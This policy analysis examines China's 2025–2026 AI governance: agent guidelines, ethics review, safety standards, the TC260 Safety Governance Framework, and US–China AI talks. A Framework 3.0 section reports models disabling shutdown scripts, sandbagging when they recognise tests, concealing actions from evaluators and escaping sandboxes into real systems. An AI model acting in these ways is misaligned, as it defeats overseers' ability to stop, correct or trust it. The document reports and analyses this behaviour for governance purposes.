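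The guidelines cite no statute. They carry out the State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025, a policy for spreading AI through the economy. It sets a target of more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, so the guidelines promote agents as much as they control them. Of their 38 points, 19 describe possible uses, from scheduling factory production to preparing court documents, and ten deal with security and governance.

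One of the main safety passages calls for tools that improve the ability to "detect, intervene in, block, and recover from non-compliant agent behavior", in Sinocism's translation. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes this as a requirement on developers. One can reasonably infer that regulators expect developers to have these abilities, but the passage is in a chapter on technical foundations and does not specify who must have the tools, how well they must work or by when.

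The guidelines also divide an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. The user should know about the agent's autonomous actions and keep the final say over them. For instance, a payment agent might compare prices by itself but need permission to buy. The guidelines leave the boundaries for particular products to later work.

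According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, developers and researchers should guard against technical risks including data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "loss of operational control". In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official also lists "behavioral loss-of-control" (行为失控), privacy leaks and unauthorised actions as risks, and attributes them to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions.

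Neither text defines the term. Given the terms around it, it most naturally means an agent that exceeds its permissions or that its user cannot stop, which can happen even if the agent has no plan to escape. Geopolitechs notes that the guidelines do not centre on catastrophic risk, and that many Chinese experts consider the more dramatic scenarios unrealistic because people can still limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions or shut it down. That argument assumes the agent cannot get around these controls, so it is also a reason to test them.

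The guidelines would regulate agents more strictly in "sensitive sectors and key industries". There, the cyberspace authorities and sector regulators would decide which uses to permit and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely mostly on companies' own assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. An office agent with access to a company's whole email system could therefore face lighter supervision than a simple medical agent.

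Regulators cannot punish a company for ignoring the guidelines, because they are a normative document with no penalty clause. The passage on filing and recalls refers regulators to existing laws, regulations and standards. Suppose a company's purchasing agent places orders without permission and keeps running after staff try to stop it. If the agent also leaks customers' data, officials can use the Personal Information Protection Law. If neglected network security caused the failure, the Cybersecurity Law may apply. If the agent is part of a generative AI service for the public, officials can look to the 2023 measures. But if a company uses its own agent internally and the only failure is that the agent ignores a stop command, it is hard to see which existing AI rule the company has broken.

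The guidelines could gain legal force later. They support compulsory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and call for faster research into policies and regulations on agents in general. The CAC could also write a departmental rule on agents, as it did for companions, if it found a legal basis for one.

### Ethics review reaches research before release

The third text, on ethics review, is the only one of the three to impose a procedure on AI research itself. It applies to scientific research, technical development and other AI work in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. It can cover a project even if the developer never offers a product to the public. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates the text in full.

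The measures grew out of a general system of research ethics. In March 2022 the general offices of the Party and the State Council issued joint opinions on the subject. In September 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other departments issued trial measures on ethics review in all fields of science and technology. *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), by the industry ministry's science and technology department, explains that the 2023 measures set the basic procedures and standards, and that the 2026 text adapts the scope, application documents, review criteria and simplified procedure to AI. The 2026 text also adds a chapter on services such as testing, training and help for small companies. In *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), the expert Wei Yiming calls the new text an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing system.

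Leadership changed between the two texts. The science ministry still coordinates research ethics nationwide, but the industry ministry, with other departments, is responsible for AI ethics and for interpreting the new measures.

The legal rank of the ethics measures is less certain than their title suggests. The companion rule was a numbered joint order, but the ten departments attached the ethics measures to a notice to their local counterparts, as the text in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* shows. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "trial guideline", while Legal 500 describes the ethics review as mandatory. Publishing the measures with a notice suggests that they are a normative document. If so, a company could dispute any duty that appears only in the measures.

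### Committees, service centres and government experts

Universities, research institutes, companies and other bodies that do AI research must set up an ethics committee. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and at least five members must attend a normal review meeting. The person in charge of a project submits a plan that covers its algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. In most cases it must review an approved project at least once a year, and it can suspend or end the work if the risks change.

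An organisation without a suitable committee can send a project to a service centre. Local authorities and ministries may set up these centres at existing institutions and must supervise them. The centres also offer training and advice. A centre can review a project in place of the organisation's committee or re-examine one that a committee has approved, but it cannot do both for the same project.

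Projects on a special list need a further review by experts whom a ministry or provincial authority selects. The list has three categories:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, life or health
- models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health

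The list largely continues the system that began in 2023, which Geopolitechs says already singled out these kinds of AI. Companies owned by the central government and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the relevant ministry, and everyone else applies to the local authority. The experts have 30 days to assess whether the first review was compliant and reasonable. The original committee or centre then makes the final decision based on their opinion, and must check the project about every six months.

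Geopolitechs calls this a "quasi-administrative approval process". Formally, a company's own committee approves the project and the government does not issue a licence. A notice from ten departments could not lawfully create one. But if the committee must follow the experts when they reject a project, the result for the researchers is much the same as being refused a licence.

### How much the review would find out about a dangerous model

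Reviewers must consider whether a system is "controllable and trustworthy". They look at whether it can withstand extreme situations and interference, whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. A committee could reasonably use this criterion to ask whether a model obeys a stop command or behaves differently during testing.

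The measures do not require tests for deception, self-copying or resistance to shutdown. They also set no threshold of computing power or ability above which a model automatically needs review. The person in charge of a project must apply for review if the project may create ethical risks, so the developer makes the first judgement about its own work.

The expert list has a similar gap. A developer training a powerful general model for its own programmers could argue that the model is not meant to influence public opinion or make decisions in a dangerous setting. The project might then get only an internal review, however capable the model became. The industry and science ministries can amend the list, so they could add such models without waiting for an AI law.

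Article 26 exempts some listed projects from expert review if rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI already subject them to filing or approval, and ethics is part of that check. The industry ministry presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption makes sense for a chatbot that has already been examined thoroughly, but the CAC examines a public service around its launch, whereas ethics review is supposed to begin during research. The article does not make clear whether a developer can skip expert review early on because it expects to file the finished service later. If so, the exemption would remove outside expert review before release for many of China's leading chatbot models, though their developers would still need approval from an internal committee or a service centre.

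The measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers officials to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and other rules. A research team that mishandles personal data could face a large fine. If a team skips the review but breaks no data or security rule, officials would have to find a penalty elsewhere, most likely in the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress.

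The system is also still being developed. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that in May the industry ministry began a pilot programme in provinces with national pilot zones for AI innovation. The announcement mentions algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as growing risks. The companion rule also addresses emotional dependence.

### The industry ministry's safety benchmark

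In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is under the industry ministry, began building a benchmark, a common set of tests, for the safety of AI models. On 13 July it published a notice inviting companies and experts to help, with applications due the next day. The centre argued that existing frameworks were inadequate and that industry needed a standard testing platform to support compliance, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

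The benchmark is to test generative AI for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It combines human oversight with stress tests and automated "fuzzing", which feeds a system many unusual inputs to find failures. The targets include invented facts, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Tests of value alignment might reveal some dangerous tendencies, but the published description does not mention tests for loss of control.

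Helping to build the benchmark is voluntary, and nothing in Chen's report suggests that developers will have to submit their models to it. A ministry could later give the tests legal weight by writing them into a compulsory standard or a rule, or by accepting the results as evidence of compliance.

The planned tests cover 31 risks in five categories. The technical standard that companies follow for the CAC's security assessments also lists 31 risks, so the centre appears to have adopted at least part of the existing list. That would spare companies from preparing for two sets of criteria, but the tests would keep the standard's emphasis on content.

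### How the ministries divide the work

The CAC mainly acts when a service reaches the public. The 2023 measures and the companion rule both apply to companies whose services do so, and Latham & Watkins thinks that internal use and research probably fall outside the companion rule. The industry ministry deals more with how organisations develop AI and use it in production, while the science ministry oversees the wider system of research ethics. Agents can belong to more than one of these fields, because the same product may be a consumer service, a factory tool and a research project.

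Other texts from 2026 show a similar division. Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) lists two that appeared at about the same time as the companion rule: a CAC draft on "digital virtual humans", which appear on screens, and the industry ministry's system of standards for humanoid robots and other AI with a physical body. The industry ministry also comes first among the eight bodies behind a policy on AI in factories, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

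The order in which issuing bodies are listed is a poor guide to the CAC's influence, though. The CAC is second on the manufacturing policy, under its Party name, and also second in CSET's translation of an earlier draft of the ethics measures, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. In the final ethics measures it is eighth of ten, apparently under its state name. Protocol may explain the drop, since a Party office would normally rank ahead of most government bodies. Article 29 of the ethics measures is better evidence of who leads, because it gives responsibility for AI ethics to the industry ministry.

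The two systems overlap most for a company that builds a companion on its own model. During development, the company's ethics committee has to review the project if it raises ethical risks, and government experts may have to check the committee's decision. At launch, the company needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the CAC's rules. Article 9 of the companion rule also requires the company to have an ethics review system, so the CAC can ask about a procedure that the industry ministry oversees. The exemption from expert review is meant to remove one of the duplicate checks.

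The CAC signed the ethics measures and the industry ministry signed the companion rule, and neither has publicly objected to the other's role. The agent guidelines commit both to a joint working mechanism with the NDRC and call for coordination with ethics review. Ministries may well have argued over these provisions in private, but the published texts show only what they agreed on, so their overlapping roles do not prove rivalry.

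For a model that stays inside a company, the division leaves most of the supervision to the company's own ethics committee.

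## Official documents that name loss of control

Most official guidance on models that resist their operators is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. A Chinese standards committee published the Framework in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. Each version includes the risk that people lose control of AI, but none creates a duty that officials could enforce against a company.

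The committee is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). It formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards body, but the CAC guides its work on AI.

The Chinese literature contains no definition of "loss of control" (失控) for AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. The centre explains that in ordinary usage the word can mean that a system no longer follows its rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer steer and manage it. It would cover both an office agent that exceeds its permissions and an AI that seizes power from humanity. A mention of 失控 in an official document therefore does not by itself show which danger the drafters meant.

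### One sentence in the 2024 version

TC260 released version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, during China's annual Cybersecurity Week. The CAC coordinated the release, and TC260 gathered contributions from across the AI field, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers loss of control in a single sentence at the end of its list of risks. The English text warns that AI might in future acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to take control from humans. The Chinese wording seems more guarded, since The Straits Times renders it as saying that such a future "could not be ruled out". The sentence appears under ethical risks, after discrimination and changing attitudes to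 work, education and having children.

The countermeasures do not fit the danger well. TC260 (2024) proposes two technical measures against ethical risks. Developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI systems in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure should have efficient emergency controls. Only the emergency controls could help against a model that was copying itself, but the laboratory training that model might not belong to a key sector.

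Developers also get a page of general advice. They should find reliable alignment algorithms (methods of making a model's behaviour match human values), test their models regularly, sometimes in simulated environments, and report the results in detail. They should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. Users in key sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and be ready to switch quickly to manual work.

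One proposal in version 1.0 comes close to a rule for frontier models. TC260 wanted the authorities to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", and to require safety protection for them from design to maintenance. It gave no figure for the threshold and named no agency to keep the register. The ten departments that issued the ethics review measures of 2026 could have set a threshold in them but did not.

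### What the 2025 version added

The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, led the work on version 2.0, which appeared on 15 September 2025. The CAC's announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, calls it a "technical document" of TC260. The acknowledgements list Alibaba, Huawei, universities, leading research laboratories and the main technical organisations close to the government, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

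The drafters made the scenario more specific, writing that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources, copied itself and sought power, according to The Straits Times. If a model can become much more capable without warning, officials cannot rely on watching finished products for early signs of trouble, so testing during development becomes more important.

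Version 2.0 also adds a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

The new countermeasures deal more directly with control. Sheehan and Singer point to "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and to an appendix that calls for a human control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. Circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes wrong, are useful only if the model cannot disable them, so a regulator that relied on them would also need a way to test them.

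Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures for the stages of an AI system's life. During development, a company should be able to roll back to an earlier version of its model. It should check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, then keep logs and watermark outputs once the system is running.

Much of the new material has little to do with a model escaping. TC260 added a discussion of job losses and expanded the passages on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also addressed the dangers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for the first time. Criminals could train malicious versions, and a defect in one model could spread to the many products built on it. TC260 proposes a stronger assessment of how flaws spread, but Sheehan and Singer find this answer unsatisfying.

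The addition with the most legal potential is probably a risk-grading scheme that considers how intelligent an AI system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes five levels of risk. Because intelligence is a separate factor, a very capable model could in principle receive a high risk grade before anyone had given it a dangerous task. The Zhejiang scholars' draft AI law would rule out grading a model on its capability alone.

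### The 2026 version describes behaviour that has already occurred

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It drew on the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits the Framework to "the Chinese government", which overstates its authority, since it is a committee's technical document.

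In 2024 TC260 treated loss of control as an ethical question for the future. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still mentions, among AI's wider effects on society, that AI might escape human control. But it now also places several warning signs near the start of its list of risks, under model security: to finish a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

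A box in the text gives three examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores, and intruded into real outside systems.

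TC260 names no companies, but its example of real intrusions probably refers to a July 2026 break-in by escaped OpenAI agents, which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face investigated and The Straits Times mentions. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control a model, interrupt it or trust safety test results.

The Framework's preface goes further, stating that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The Framework calls for research on shared norms for catastrophic risks and adds an appendix of about nine pages on managing the risks of agents. It also calls for laws, which it could not itself enact, along with monitoring, warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

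### The Framework's legal force

None of the Framework's three versions (2024, 2025 and 2026) creates enforceable duties. TC260 cannot issue departmental rules, and it published all three texts as guidance. The CAC could not fine a developer merely for ignoring the advice on circuit breakers. Officials would have to show that the developer had also broken a statute or a rule, for instance by neglecting its duties under the Cybersecurity Law. The Framework might help them argue about what adequate security looks like.

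This is also true of the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to which Sheehan and Singer compare China's framework. They expect China to turn its own into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

### How a technical text becomes a condition for launch

A technical text can bind companies in practice without any change in its legal rank. The security standard for generative AI services shows how:

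1. The CAC creates a general duty. Its 2023 measures require a security assessment but leave the detailed tests to other texts.
2. TC260 writes the details. In February 2024 it published a technical document on the basic security requirements for generative AI services, which listed the risks to test for.
3. Regulators use the text in the filing process. Developers have to assess their service against it and hand in the results.
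4. The filing controls access to the market. A company that cannot produce a satisfactory assessment will struggle to complete its filing and launch.
5. TC260 turns the technical document into a national standard. It circulated a draft in May 2024, and the standard followed in 2025.

The national standard is recommended, so no law requires a company to use it. A developer could assess its model by another method and argue that this satisfied the 2023 measures. But it would have to persuade the same officials who handle its filing, and few companies would delay a product to make that argument.

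This process suits the CAC because TC260 can revise a standard much more easily than the legislature can amend a statute. But a recommended standard has even less legal authority to add obligations than a departmental rule, so each new test needs some connection to the assessment that the measures require, and through it to the statutes on networks and data. A company might challenge a shutdown test for lacking this connection, although the CAC could defend the test as a matter of network security.

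### What the security standard tests

The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers from services that need high reliability. None of these risks involves a model that resists shutdown, copies itself or deceives its evaluators.

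The testing method would also have to change to detect such behaviour. An evaluator can test content by asking a model many questions and judging the answers, but testing for loss of control requires giving the model tools and a task, trying to stop it, and watching what it does. A model that answers every political question to the CAC's satisfaction could still disable the script meant to shut it down.

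The technical document of February 2024 included a general request that providers pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but no test for any of them. The May draft of the national standard did not specify long-term risks, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker thought that version 1.0 of the Framework, which had just appeared, might indicate what the standards bodies would do next.

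One practical reason to leave out such tests is that nobody has a fully reliable way to measure these risks yet. Sheehan and Singer consider the science immature everywhere, and China's system for evaluating frontier risks less developed than the American one. But some tests exist. Concordia AI runs a platform that evaluates models for frontier risks. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the archive of its *AI Safety in China*. TC260 could start with such tests and revise them as methods improve.

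Even a good test in this standard would miss models that developers use only internally, because the assessment covers only services for the public.

### Standards on frontier risk in 2025 and 2026

TC260 quickly began turning the Framework into standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it released a draft plan of the existing and future standards needed to implement the Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that technical standards plans included frontier risks at about that time. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading AI risks.

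The committee has also set up a working group on AI safety. A special group for emerging technologies used to handle the subject along with others such as quantum computing. The working group first met on 31 March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", AI Safety in China reports. The group's vice-chairs include experts from CNCERT and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the people writing the standards have close links to agencies that might later use them.

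The main texts from these two years are these:

| Date | Subject | Body | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Plan for AI safety standards | TC260 | Draft plan |
| 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | TC260 | In force; compulsory |
| 2025 | Security of generative AI services | TC260 | In force; recommended, but used in filing |
| September 2025 | Classifying and grading AI risks | TC260 | Call for drafters |
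| September 2025 | Emergency response to AI incidents | TC260 | Practice guide; voluntary |
| January 2026 | Security of AI applications | TC260's secretariat | Draft practice guide; voluntary |
| March 2026 | 121 planned industry standards, including one on AI safety | Industry ministry | Consultation on plans |
| November 2026 | Risks of generative AI | Market regulator, with other countries | Proposal for an international standard |

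The only compulsory text in the table deals with labels. The emergency response guide does not explicitly address frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. TC260's secretariat describes practice guides as technical documents that publicise laws and standards and offer guidance, so the January 2026 draft will not be binding on its own. But its drafters include two large state banks and technical bodies for health, education, transport and emergency management. That may help the guidance reach the ministries in charge of those fields, which could then write parts of it into their own rules.

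The industry ministry plans a narrower, technical AI safety standard, which would set security requirements for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data. 每日经济新闻's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026) lists the standard among its related news. Secure connections could limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves, but they would not reveal whether a model was trying to deceive its operators.

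Beijing Review's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) says the international proposal responds to deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data. The totals that officials like to quote are also a poor guide to frontier risk, because many such standards help companies build and sell AI. China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that an industry ministry official put the number of key AI standards at nearly 200 in August 2026.

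### Do the authorities take the risk seriously?

The case that Chinese authorities take loss of control seriously rests partly on how the Framework has changed. In two years, TC260 went from including one cautious sentence about the future to describing specific failures that developers had observed. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Sheehan and Singer treat such commentaries as useful evidence of how influential scholars read the text. The Straits Times concludes that the authorities consider the danger serious enough to plan for.

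Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 of the Framework was aimed mainly at Chinese agencies, standards bodies and developers. This matters because a text written mainly for foreign governments would be weaker evidence of domestic plans. TC260 does present the Framework as carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme, and publishes it in English as well as Chinese. But it releases each version at a domestic event, and a week after the 2025 release China took a different AI initiative to the United Nations. The drafting work that followed both early versions also supports Sheehan and Singer's conclusion.

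Sceptics can reply that the Framework is not binding. Loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, and the binding rules have mostly addressed the older concern with content. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in a 2025 report because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Even version 3.0 calls the innovative development of AI the first priority. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so officials can also count censorship or protection against hackers as progress on AI safety.

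Geopolitechs also suggests an institutional motive, arguing that the CAC became reluctant to issue new binding rules after the generative AI measures and keeps its influence through the Framework's yearly updates. This is an inference, but it fits the contrast between the detailed Framework and the lack of duties behind it. The CAC's 2026 rule on AI companions shows that the reluctance had limits.

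An analyst in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* takes a position between the two, arguing that Beijing has put AI safety on its agenda as a subject it needs to think through but has not made up its mind. This seems to fit the evidence best. The Framework shows real concern among the experts the CAC has gathered, and the CAC has let them publish increasingly direct warnings. But the Framework does not show that officials would delay a Chinese company's product because a model had resisted shutdown in a test.

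The case that regulators take loss of control seriously would be much stronger if the standard on grading risks placed the most capable models in the top level because of their abilities, and a rule then required developers to pass a shutdown or deception test before using them. A smaller step would be to add such a test, with a pass mark, to the security standard for generative AI. Companies would notice quickly because they already need an assessment to complete their filing. If TC260 instead publishes a version 4.0 with graver warnings while the security standard still tests mainly content, the sceptics will have the better argument.

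## A ratified treaty and the understandings with Washington

In 2026 China made international promises on AI through a treaty and through political commitments. The treaty founds the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed it in July, and the NPC Standing Committee ratified it on 6 November. The political commitments, which are not treaties and need no ratification, are understandings between Xi Jinping and US President Donald Trump. They build on talks with the Biden administration in 2024.

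The treaty has a much stronger legal form than the understandings, but it apparently requires little of China on safety. The understandings cover serious AI incidents and the use of AI in war, and the Chinese and US governments describe some of them differently.

### An organisation based in Shanghai

Li Qiang, the premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. Twenty-nine countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first founding member to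 approve the agreement. It counts 38 founding members, so more countries may have signed since July.

The organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. It will aim to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions no duty to test models, report accidents, limit training or admit inspectors. EconoTimes reports that China says the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the Global South, which sounds closer to development aid than to arms control.

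Agreements of this type usually require members to pay contributions and take part in the organisation's meetings, and require the host to grant it legal immunities. China's firm obligations are probably of this kind. The aim of "safe" AI is too general to require a government to do anything specific about a model that resists shutdown. The organisation might write safety standards later, but whether members would have to follow them depends on the powers the agreement gives it.

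### Which agreements need the legislature

China's constitution divides treaty-making among three institutions. The State Council concludes treaties and agreements with foreign states (Article 89). The NPC Standing Committee decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements" (Article 67), and the president then ratifies them in line with its decision (Article 81).

The constitution does not specify which agreements are important. The Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, which the Standing Committee passed in 1990, lists them and provides two simpler procedures for agreements that are not on the list.

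| Route | Agreements | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Peace, friendship and other political treaties; borders; extradition and judicial assistance; agreements that conflict with Chinese statutes; agreements whose parties require ratification; "other" agreements that need it | NPC Standing Committee; the president then ratifies |
| Approval | Agreements not listed above, if the State Council's rules or the parties require approval | State Council |
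| Filing or registration | All remaining agreements | The department that signed, which files the text with the State Council or, if it signed in its own name, registers it with the Foreign Ministry |

The list of treaties that need ratification includes those that conflict with Chinese statutes. This protects the legislature, since the State Council could otherwise override a law by signing an agreement abroad. An AI treaty that obliged China to hand over information protected by its secrecy laws would therefore need ratification. AI itself is not on the list, so whether an AI agreement needs ratification depends on its content and on whether the parties write in a ratification requirement.

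The Standing Committee has not explained why the Shanghai agreement needed ratification. The agreement probably requires it, as the founding texts of international organisations commonly do. The committee also ratified the founding texts of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015 and the International Organization for Mediation in 2025, both headquartered in China.

### From signature to ratification

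The treaty law requires the Foreign Ministry or another responsible department to send the signed agreement to the State Council, which examines it and submits it to the Standing Committee.

On 4 November the Council of Chairpersons, the Standing Committee's leadership, heard a report on the committee's deliberations and reviewed a draft decision to ratify the agreement. According to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026), the council then sent the draft to the full committee, which was already in session. The committee voted on 6 November, less than four months after the signing. It can move faster on a treaty than on most bills because it cannot rewrite a text that other governments have already signed. It can only accept the treaty, reject it or attach reservations, which exempt China from particular clauses.

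The committee's one-sentence decision approves the agreement that China's representative signed in Shanghai on 16 July. The decision contains no reservations and no instructions to any ministry.

Xi signed six presidential orders that day, but none concerned the treaty. Five promulgated new or amended laws, as Xinhua reports, and the sixth announced Li Lecheng's removal as minister of industry and information technology. Ratification uses a separate document, which the president signs and the foreign minister countersigns. China then deposits it with whoever keeps the treaty's official records.

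### The 2024 talks in Geneva and Lima

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to them the previous November. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The delegation also included officials from the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC, the industry ministry and the office that runs the Party's foreign affairs commission, so the bodies that write most of China's AI rules attended under a diplomat's leadership.

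The two governments issued separate accounts of the talks. In its account, the United States raised the misuse of AI, "including by" China. In its own, China objected to US restrictions on its AI industry and called for the United Nations to take the main role in AI governance. The two governments announced no agreement and did not hold another round before Biden left office.

Xi and Biden achieved more in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear point in their accounts of the meeting, which makes it the best-documented US–Chinese commitment on AI from these years.

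The promise is also narrow. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but an AI system could still analyse the warning data on which a leader bases that decision. Neither government offered the other a way to check compliance. China probably gave up little by making the promise, since a Chinese leader would hardly want to hand this decision to a machine.

### From the trade talks to the Washington summit

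Talks on AI between the two countries' leaders resumed under Trump. At a summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In July, China's Foreign Ministry said it was willing to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI.

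The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides, a Commerce Ministry spokesman said at a briefing reported by the state broadcaster CCTV. The dialogue was part of the eighth round of trade talks, which also covered tariff cuts and a new trade council. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that follow-up work will also go through the trade talks.

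A vice-premier far outranks the head of a Foreign Ministry department, so China has given the subject more weight than it did in Geneva. Until 2023 He Lifeng ran the NDRC, which now has a task force on the AI law. But the Commerce Ministry did not say whether the CAC or any other AI regulator took part. The link to trade could also be a weakness, because if a dispute over tariffs or chips stopped the trade talks, the discussion of AI risks might stop too.

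Before the leaders met, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents and that senior officials would discuss AI again in Shenzhen about two months later. Phoenix Television was reporting his statement by 21 September, and both governments confirmed the agreement after the summit.

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version of the results: the two countries would establish a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for "AI-related incidents". The White House had released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late the night before. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet by November and a channel for "SI incidents".

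"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Asked about this by a reporter, China's Foreign Ministry replied that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, but it did not adopt the term. Chinese statements have continued to use "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) for China's own position.

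The difference in wording does little harm as long as both sides mean the same technology, but it would need fixing in a treaty. Many specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a lawyer could argue that the term "SI incident" covers much less than "AI-related incident".

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs at the summit and described China's one-page statement as light on details. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the relationship more durable. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump agreed to the alert system at the September meeting but was reluctant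 to add guardrails because they might weaken American leadership.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

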